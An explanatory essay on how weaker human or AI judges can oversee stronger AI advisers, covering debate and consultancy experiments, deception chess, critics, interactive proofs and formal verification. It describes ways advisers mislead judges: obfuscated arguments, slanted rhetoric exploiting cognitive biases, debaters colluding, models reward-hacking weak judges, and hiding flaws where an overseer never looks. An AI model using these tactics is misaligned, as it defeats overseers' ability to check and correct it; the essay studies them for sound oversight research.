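Nobody has given the same new proposals to novices, fluent outsiders and practitioners and then waited to see which group judged best, although this is the comparison an overseer's employer would most want. The nearest thing is Collins's 2015 marking test, in which informed social scientists did much better than uninformed ones.

The other experiments suggest that some knowledge helps most against bad advice. Jurors who understood what was wrong with a study trusted its author less, and when experts used plain language, their credentials no longer decided what jurors believed. An overseer who knows the technical vocabulary and how studies commonly go wrong should get some of the same protection without a lawyer or a translator. This knowledge is also likely to make the overseer overconfident, which a course could reduce by having specialists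 regularly mark students' judgements.

Practising in a field seems to help reviewers tell which good proposals are better, at least when the proposals are close to their own work. Li's results suggest that this advantage is small enough for favouritism to cancel much of it. Practitioners also know what usually happens between a plan and a working machine, and Sanders brought this part of his experience to LIGO. Both advantages shrink as proposals become less like anything the judge has seen. An overseer trained as a practitioner would therefore be better equipped to reject a bad superhuman plan than to recognise an excellent one.

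## AI debates and rival advisers before a weaker judge

In the mock trials about PCBs, jurors trusted the weaker expert less when a lawyer explained what was wrong with his study. An overseer of AI would benefit from similar help but may not find a human who understands the plan well enough to give it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the job to a second AI system. The overseer deliberately has two AI systems argue for opposing answers, whereas Goldman's novice happens to meet two experts who disagree.

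### How a debate works

The debaters are usually copies of the same model. Over several rounds, each defends an answer and attacks the other's arguments. A judge who knows less than they do then decides which answer is right. Developers can use the verdicts in training by rewarding the winner, or an overseer can use the debate to reach a decision.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts its answer will be right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The comparison makes ordinary AI advice look slightly worse than it is, because nobody instructs an ordinary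 AI adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Irving and colleagues hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest debater has to keep a false story consistent, while an opponent with the same knowledge needs to find only one flaw in it. One of Levy's objections to indirect argumentative justification, that a well-prepared debater can outshine a better expert, is weaker when the debaters are copies of the same model and so equally well prepared. If one side keeps winning, the reason may be that the truth is easier to defend.

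The judge also has to check only a small part of the question. Suppose two strong chess programs disagree about whether White is winning. A beginner can't evaluate the position but can ask the programs to play it out and see who gets checkmated. The beginner sees only one of an enormous number of possible lines of play, but if both programs play perfectly, that line gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge with little time could correctly answer any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time.

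Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory let the honest debater do an exponential amount of computation, which soon exceeds what any machine can do. They designed debates that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that has exponentially more. In 2018 the only experiment was a simple one with images of handwritten digits, and Irving and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether debate would work with human judges.

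### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater can't expose a false step without knowing where it is. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither side can find. The standard example, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, concerns prime numbers.

Suppose two debaters are arguing over whether a 600-digit number is prime, and it is actually the product of two large primes. Debater A claims that it is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these thousand claims is false. Debater B knows that the number is not prime, because quick tests can show this without finding the factors. But to identify the false claim, B would have to find a factor, which neither debater can do. A guess would be right one time in a thousand.

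The judge has no good way to rule. If B loses for failing to find the error, A has won with a falsehood. If the judge excuses B, a dishonest debater could defeat any long, honest argument by insisting it must contain an error somewhere. In this example B could run the quick test for the judge, but most questions have no such shortcut. A superhuman plan with a thousand steps might have one bad step that its maker doesn't know about, so the problem can arise without any dishonesty.

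In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), A, the prover, still breaks the problem into steps, but B, the estimator, only gives a probability that each step is right instead of having to find the false one. A must then choose a step and argue that B's probability for it is too high or too low. If A can't tell the false step from the true ones, A can't show that B's probabilities are wrong, so hiding the flaw no longer helps.

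The proof assumes that a true answer has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion would hold despite small errors in B's probabilities. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any one step fails may not be stable, and many engineering plans have this structure. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that debate training had made a system honest, but that argument still needs an assumption about obfuscated arguments.

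### Why a hidden text mattered

To test any of this on people, experimenters need questions that the judges can't answer but that someone else can mark. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested an arrangement called sandwiching, in which the AI knows more than the people using it but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good answers out of the AI, and the experimenters mark their answers against the experts'.

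In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise believed the model. That works well when people know things the model doesn't, but it gives them no way to catch the model's mistakes on questions they know nothing about.

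Several early experiments with human judges used questions about long reading passages. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) by letting the debaters read a passage hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in the same arrangement in 2024, and their human judges reached 88% accuracy. The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weak AI models judge strong ones on many kinds of task. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

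Debate looks better when the judge can't read the source passage, because much of the judge's problem is then missing evidence. A single consultant can leave out the sentence that matters, and many of the judges' errors in Michael's consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the evidence. In a debate, the opponent will quote the omitted sentence. In experiments where software marks quotations as genuine, the judge doesn't have to trust the debater who quotes it. In Goldman's terms, the quotation turns an esoteric statement into an exoteric one. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this to mean that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking reasoning.

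An overseer will sometimes have the same problem as those judges, such as when an AI has read ten thousand files and the overseer has read none. But an overseer could read every document behind a superhuman plan and still not know whether the plan would work.

### Debates about facts people get wrong

More recent experiments have used questions on which judges already lack knowledge or hold false beliefs, instead of hiding a text from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The questions were about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. For each technology, about half the participants started with a true general belief and half with a false one, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They chose between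 two more specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

In the main debate experiment, 41.3% of the 92 judges chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% chose it afterwards. Nineteen changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and only four changed the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than in the debates.

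The debates clearly moved people in the right direction, but final accuracy was low. Judges began below 50%, probably because a false belief about a technology leads people to wrong answers about its details. They ended with 53 of 92 answers right (58%), and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eleven. When Carro and colleagues added people who had read a debate before joining a group discussion, 61% of the combined answers were right, a result unlikely to be due to chance. Judges who started with a false general belief improved most, but still got only 44% right, up from 20%.

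Some of the marking is also open to question, because the team wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them. For example, they counted as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a careful judge might dispute.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had much stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued the cases and cited sources, and judges could ask it questions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, while over 448 consultancies it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

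Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's abstract gives figures of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The 15.2-point difference is large mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, and the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

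Rahman and colleagues also recorded what happened when a consultant disagreed with a judge. Judges who were wrong switched to a correct consultant's answer 75% of the time, while judges who were right switched to an incorrect consultant's answer 51% of the time. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but a single adviser could still often persuade them to give up a correct answer. Judges who began with the right answer abandoned it less often in debates, where they also heard the other side.

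Recchia and colleagues studied the more ordinary case in which people know that an AI is usually right. They gave 192 people questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's first answer was right on exactly 75% of the questions. People got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, which was less than they would have scored by always accepting its first answer.

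Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made no reliable difference overall, but it helped on the questions the AI had got wrong. Many of the participants who caught its mistakes had led it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that this method would fail against a system whose false claims were consistent with each other.

In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading the AI's answer. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, while the AI alone would have got 75%. Research made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Even with time and a search engine, they apparently still relied on the answer they had read first.

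| Questions and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Technologies, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| COVID-19, debate | 63% | 70% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61% | 60% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, conversation with an AI that is right 75% of the time | 55% | 71% |

### How far this is from reliable approval

Suppose an overseer reviews a hundred plans, ten of which are bad, and judges each with 70% accuracy. The overseer will approve 63 good plans and three bad ones, and reject 27 good ones. Bad plans fall from 10% of those proposed to under 5% of those approved. That reduction would be worthwhile if bad plans only cost money, but it would not be enough if one of the three could do irreversible harm.

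Using only the most confident verdicts improves accuracy somewhat. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judges were that confident.

An organisation could also use several judges. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. A majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be correct about as often (65%). Reaching 95% would take about 65 such judges, provided they made their mistakes independently, but an argument that misleads one reader of a debate will often mislead the others. Letting judges talk after the debate did not help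 (63% were right before talking and 62% after).

AI debaters that can exploit people's biases could make their verdicts less reliable. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side slanted its case. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The team had kept only slanted debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average attempt at slanting would probably have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would similarly select for tricks that work.

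The effect is about as large as the gain from debate in the COVID-19 study. If both sides used such tricks equally well, the effects might cancel out, but the judge would have more rhetoric to see through.

### Two games of deception chess

The judges in these experiments knew less than the debaters, but the questions were simple enough that a few hundred words could settle them. A judge assessing a superhuman plan would face a much wider gap in knowledge. Chess is convenient for studying such gaps because players have ratings and a computer can check afterwards which advice was good. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed training two kinds of chess adviser, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. The player would not know which kind was advising them.

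Miller and colleagues noticed that this makes the honest adviser's job harder too. The best move can look strange to a weak player, so an honest adviser may have to recommend a worse move that the player will trust. The deceptive adviser can say anything the honest one can. The researchers asked what would happen as the gap in skill grew, and whether players should follow only advice they understood.

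Volunteers from an online forum tried a version with human advisers in 2023. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which two of the player's three advisers were secretly trying to make him lose. The player's rating was equivalent to about 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers were at about 1500 to 1600. An adviser rated 700 points above the player would expect to score about 98% of the points against him. The opponent was a computer program that the organiser put at 1200 to 1300, so the player would probably have lost without help.

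He won. He concentrated on whether each suggested move was good and did not try to test the advisers. Every move he made had the support of at least one adviser, and he took it as a strong sign when all three agreed. He could recognise many good suggestions that he would not have thought of himself, and found judging moves much easier than inventing them. This supports Nguyen's view that people can sometimes recognise expertise greater than their own.

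But the player named the wrong adviser as the honest one, with 70% confidence. That adviser had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray him later, but the computer's position collapsed before he had the chance. At one point he argued against a strong-looking queen move by making up a danger that the queen would be trapped, while the honest adviser supported the move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the dishonest adviser had earned the player's trust with a warning that was accidentally true. Later in the game, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but the player was too suspicious to do it.

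In the second game, a beginner had three advisers rated about 1900 on the website Chess.com, again one honest and two deceptive. He lost to a program with an official rating of 1400, which was probably too high. Late in the game, one of the deceptive advisers told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible mistake, but time was short and the beginner took the rook at once. The program then took his queen.

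Advisers normally justify a move by describing a line of play, such as "if you take the rook, White takes your queen". A line is good evidence because the listener can check its prediction on the board. To check a longer line, the listener must picture where every piece will stand after each move and notice if the other side has a better reply. The beginner could rarely follow more than a move or two, and he sometimes misread the notation and played a move his advisers hadn't meant.

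The advisers fell back on general ideas about strategy, which gave the honest adviser less of an advantage because a deceptive one can usually find a respectable principle that favours a bad move. The theory of debate assumes that the judge can follow one line to its end, which this judge could not do.

The beginner was better than the first player at spotting liars. He was sure that one of the deceptive advisers was lying. He had not realised there were two, but when he learned this he identified the second with 90% confidence. He still lost, while the first player won despite trusting a deceptive adviser.

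Two games are weak evidence. The ratings came from different scales, the opponents differed, and both games had a three-hour limit. In the first game, the computer gave away pawns for no reason, and in the second, haste partly caused the worst mistake. The deceivers were also amateurs with no practice at deceiving.

Anyone can learn chess notation in an afternoon, and knowing it would have prevented at least one of the beginner's wrong moves in the second game. But a short course couldn't teach the beginner to follow a line six moves deep, which takes years of playing. An overseer who knew a field's vocabulary but had never worked through its problems might have the same difficulty following an adviser's reasoning.

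### Wider gaps between AI models

Researchers have measured the effect of a skill gap more systematically with AI models in every role, because models can play hundreds of games against each other. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models separately as debaters and as judges and compared these ratings with the models' general ability. On most sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but were no better at misleading a judge when they debated. Engels and colleagues expected this, because a more capable model argues better for the truth as well as against it. Consultancy has no opposing debater to provide this balance, and Khan's team found that stronger consultants persuaded judges more often and so made them less accurate.

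Engels and colleagues then used their ratings to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next once it has earned trust, and every step has to succeed. When the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. The other three methods they studied, which included searching code for hidden sabotage, would succeed between 9% and 14% of the time. All these rates fell for stronger systems. The estimate for debate assumes that the debaters oppose each other, though advanced systems might agree to deceive the judge.

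A judge can also be too close to the debaters in ability. In the experiments by Kenton's team, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters, as well as when it was much weaker. A judge that already knows what the debaters know has little to gain from hearing them and may be talked out of a right answer. Carro and colleagues saw a similar drop when they replaced their human judges with Claude Sonnet 4, which was right 85% of the time before the debates and 79% afterwards, though the difference could be due to chance.

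Debate may help more with training than with single decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge only marked the answers, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a second model criticised each answer, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. This is encouraging because training on a weak judge's approval taught the models in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment to defend wrong answers. But the critic could also learn to exploit the judge unless the team limited what the critic could do.

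### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a weak judge benefits from debate. In their setup, one model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second model, the critic, wrote whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers withheld no information from the judge and did not require the other models to defend answers they disagreed with.

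In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models tested, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the solution's author, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The score gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. If the critic claimed that a program would fail on a certain input, the judge worked through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Without a critic, one of these judges checked the work in 67% to 82% of the cases it got right, but with a critic that fell to between 16% and 31%.

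Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of these two conditions from that of general ability, since the successful pairs were also the most capable. But the result fits the human evidence. The chess beginner had an honest critic far better than he was, and he could not check what the critic said.

A single round of criticism worked as well as a longer debate, which would save an overseer much reading. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the judge's work, by having the AI systems cooperate to narrow a complicated disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify.

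For a human overseer, the two conditions conflict as the gap in knowledge grows. A critic that knows more is more likely to notice a flaw the overseer would miss, but the overseer is less likely to be able to test its objection. An overseer can easily test "This program crashes if the list is empty", however clever the critic is. "This drug combination will stop working after six months" may be just as true and important, but a patient who has to choose a treatment now can't wait six months to check it.

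## Checking an argument you could not have produced

A person can sometimes test a much stronger adviser without following the adviser's reasoning. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her the balls, puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. If she does get 20 in a row, he has strong evidence that she can see a difference, even though he can't see it himself.

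Computer scientists call an exchange like this an interactive proof. A prover, who may have unlimited computing power, tries to convince a verifier who has very little. The procedure is complete if an honest prover can nearly always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if no prover, however clever or dishonest, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. The test with the balls works because the man knows the right answer to each question and his friend can't predict his coin. He doesn't need a second adviser to argue against her, as he would in a debate, and he doesn't have to judge her honesty. But he learns only that the balls look different to her, perhaps because one has a scratch.

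### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a more useful example in 1977. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying one matrix by another. Suppose an AI system returns a matrix C as the product of A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The verifier can test C without multiplying A by B. She tosses a coin n times to make a list of zeros and ones, called a random vector. She multiplies B by the vector, then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by the vector. If C is the true product, the two answers must match.

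For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the AI system gives the last number as 13. There are four possible vectors, all equally likely:

| Random vector | A × (B × vector) | C × vector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error caught |
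| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error caught |

The test catches any wrong answer at least half the time. Let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. When the verifier multiplies row j of D by her vector, the total includes that entry if the vector's k-th number is 1 and leaves it out if it is 0. Whatever the rest of the row adds up to, the total can't be zero in both cases, so at least one of them exposes the error. With 20 separate random vectors, the probability that a wrong answer passes all 20 tests is at most 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

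Each round takes about 3n² steps. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, while ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion. Faster methods exist, but until recently nobody knew how fast they could get. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that many researchers expected the number of steps to fall to roughly n², which would have left checking with little advantage for large matrices. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that computing the product takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. This is a rare case in which someone has proved that checking an answer takes less work than producing it.

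### When the checker makes mistakes

A person checking an argument can make mistakes that a computer running Freivalds' test would not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, models such a fallible verifier. A language model makes a claim, which stays fixed throughout the review. In each round, the person asks for some detail and checks it. If a check fails, they reject the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, and they accept the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold they set beforehand. If they run out of rounds first, they reject it. Questions that only help them understand an answer use up rounds but add no evidence.

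The weight of a passed check depends on two numbers. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that they do carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q)

For Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. If the person is right 98% of the time, p is 0.51. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/p, or about 1.96. Someone willing to accept a false claim 5% of the time sets the threshold at 1/0.05, or 20, and reaches it after five passes.

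The paper's soundness theorem guarantees that a false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold, however the language model adapts its answers. The proof treats the evidence like a gambler's money. When the claim is false, each bet multiplies the money by 1/p with a probability of at most p and otherwise loses it all, so on average the money doesn't grow. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most one chance in 20 of ever reaching 20, since otherwise he would have more than 1 on average.

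The completeness theorem gives a minimum probability that the person will accept a true claim from an honest model, assuming the threshold can be reached. To calculate it, multiply the chance that the model answers adequately by the chance that the person checks the answer correctly, then multiply the results for all rounds. The table applies both theorems to Freivalds' test, for a person who is right 98% of the time and a model that always answers adequately.

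| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 67% |

Twenty checks make a false acceptance extremely unlikely, but a person who gets each one right 98% of the time will get all 20 right only 67% of the time, so they might reject a third of the true claims. A sensible person would redo a failed calculation before rejecting anything, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Redoing the work is easy with arithmetic but harder when a step calls for judgement.

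Splitting a job into small checks can be better than doing it all at once. Zhang and colleagues compare two people checking the product of two 20-row matrices. One multiplies the matrices directly, and the other spends the same total effort on five rounds of Freivalds' test. The first could accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time and the second 3.3%. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If direct multiplication were half as tiring as assumed, its error rate would fall to 3.4%. Nobody has measured this with real people.

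The theorems also require checks with a known chance of exposing an error, which ordinary conversation doesn't provide. The same paper describes simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 freely questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted unchanged 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku's approval was therefore evidence that an answer was correct on the science questions, which it could partly follow, but not on the harder exam.

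### One bad requirement in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also discuss a conference schedule that an AI system has produced. The organiser can list every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. For ten sessions, there are 100 requirements. If the schedule violates only one and the organiser checks a random sample, her chance of catching the violation equals the share of the requirements she checks. Twenty checks give her a 20% chance. To reach 95% she has to check 95 requirements, which is almost as much work as checking all 100.

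Her task gets harder if she draws a requirement at random each time, so that the same one can come up again, and does only 90% of her checks correctly. She then needs 332 passed checks in a row before she can accept the schedule with a 5% risk of error. Sampling works much better when mistakes are common. If the schedule violated ten of the 100 requirements, a sample of 25 different requirements would catch at least one violation 95% of the time.

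Freivalds' test can catch a single wrong number among a hundred million because the random vector combines every column of the matrix. The organiser's sample keeps each requirement separate, so it can easily miss a single bad one. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that any formal proof can be rewritten so that checking a few random spots exposes an error anywhere in it. This result, the PCP theorem, would be very useful to an overseer who could first write the whole plan as a formal proof.

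An experienced organiser would look first at keynote speakers who also sit on panels, rather than choosing at random. Zhang and colleagues let her follow such hunches, but their guarantee counts only random checks. If only one check in five is random, she needs 1,663 passes. She would probably find most honest mistakes quickly by following her hunches, but a dishonest adviser who knew her habits could put the conflict somewhere she never looks. An overseer's knowledge of how plans usually go wrong has the same weakness.

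### Judges who saw one step at a time

Most arguments don't come with a complete list of requirements, so someone has to break them into parts. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested factored evaluation, in which people who each see only one part of an argument judge the whole together. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert supported this claim with several smaller ones, each backed by quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the smaller claims. Each participant saw a single step, such as one small claim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be right. An argument passed only if every step passed.

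Ought's experiment used 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the most favourable way of combining the judges' estimates, the method accepted 11 arguments, ten of them for true claims. It rejected the other 14 true claims along with 24 false ones, so it was right about 34 of the 49, or 69%. Ought chose that way of combining estimates after seeing the results. Two other reasonable choices gave 59% and 55%, because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

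False claims usually got through because the judges overlooked missing evidence or because a single step was still complicated. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. No short quotation made this clear, though remarks scattered through the review did, such as a mention that one character had finished college. A patient could make a similar mistake by checking each drug in a treatment plan separately and missing that two of them interact.

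The judges struggled even though they were reading about films, which most people understand. Dividing an argument into parts helps if each part is simple and the parts leave nothing out, but somebody has to understand the whole argument to know that nothing is missing.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many proposals for supervising AI assume that checking work is usually easier than doing it. A related conjecture in computer science, P ≠ NP, implies that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Instagram took a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether the website works. But a quick look would not reveal whether it leaks passwords.

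Paul Christiano, who helped to propose debate, bases his optimism on ordinary experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. His best example comes from a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something malicious. He looked at some entries and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick when someone pointed it out. An AI critic could therefore help an overseer who would not have found the flaws alone. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues similarly in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

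The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees, arguing in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking seems easier because people think of problems whose solutions happen to be easy to check. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Christiano replied that an overseer could send back any program that didn't obviously stop. This works if the overseer can recognise what is unclear. Wentworth worries about an adversary who looks for a program that seems certain to stop but isn't.

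Wentworth gives a stronger example, with no adversary, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he thoroughly researched the keyboard, fridge or carpet in his house, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. This is his expectation rather than a survey result, and one reader replied that research into popular products had mostly turned up good features he had missed. Still, people can plausibly use something every day without noticing its flaws.

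In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argued that people can't foresee all the effects of a plan that depends on facts only an AI system knows. He gave the example of people in the thirteenth century who have a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air came out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics.

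Those people could build the machine and feel the cold air, so they could check that it worked. Checking that it was safe would be much harder. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and leaks killed people in the 1920s. Manufacturers then switched to CFCs, which seemed harmless. Chemists took more than forty years to realise that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

Christiano is probably right that people can often confirm a flaw when someone shows it to them, and Wentworth and Yudkowsky are right that confirming the absence of flaws is much harder. An overseer who approves a plan needs some assurance that it has no serious flaw, and AI critics help only to the extent that they would find such flaws and report them. Christiano said he would take the pessimists more seriously if they could produce attacks that were still hard to recognise after someone had explained them. Wentworth answered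 that people would tend not to notice such cases even if they were common. People could settle some of these disputes about software by running the attack on a test machine, but a patient has no equivalent way to test a treatment before taking it.

### Proofs that a machine can check

An adviser can make its work easier to check by supplying a formal proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checking program tests whether every step follows from the rules. The program can do this without any understanding of the mathematics, and it applies the same test to a superhuman system's proof as to a student's. Formal checking matters because models make mistakes in ordinary prose. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry in October 2026 after someone found a sign error, and none of the three had a formal proof.

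Formal proofs also leave people with much less to read. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication is 111 pages long, but Maier found the file that states the theorem in Lean short and readable. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the whole proof and running it through two different checking programs.

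The reader still has to know whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Here the two don't quite match, because the paper covers methods that use division, while the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Maier explains that the difference hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, avoiding division need not make the number of steps grow faster. A reader who didn't know Strassen's result could not tell whether the difference was serious.

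Readers also need expertise to see what else a proof shows. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed a second major result in the matrix paper. One step of the proof implied a new lower limit on the size of any circuit that tests whether all the items in a list are different. Researchers had sought such a limit since the 1970s, but OpenAI had not mentioned this one. The Lean proof covered a more abstract kind of network, so Go Check Yourself added a formal proof of the link to ordinary circuits. The checking program had accepted the crucial step without flagging its importance.

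### The lattice results

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four encryption papers containing results found by unreleased Claude models. The papers concern lattice cryptography, which hides a secret in a regular grid of points with very many dimensions. The grid is easy to navigate with the right key and extremely hard without it. Organisations are adopting these systems because large quantum computers could break older ones. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use grids with extra algebraic structure for efficiency.

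The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm for attacking some of these structured problems. Its running time rises far more slowly than cryptographers had expected as the structured parts of a grid grow. Lean had checked the proofs, so someone who knew only this could have concluded that the standards were broken.

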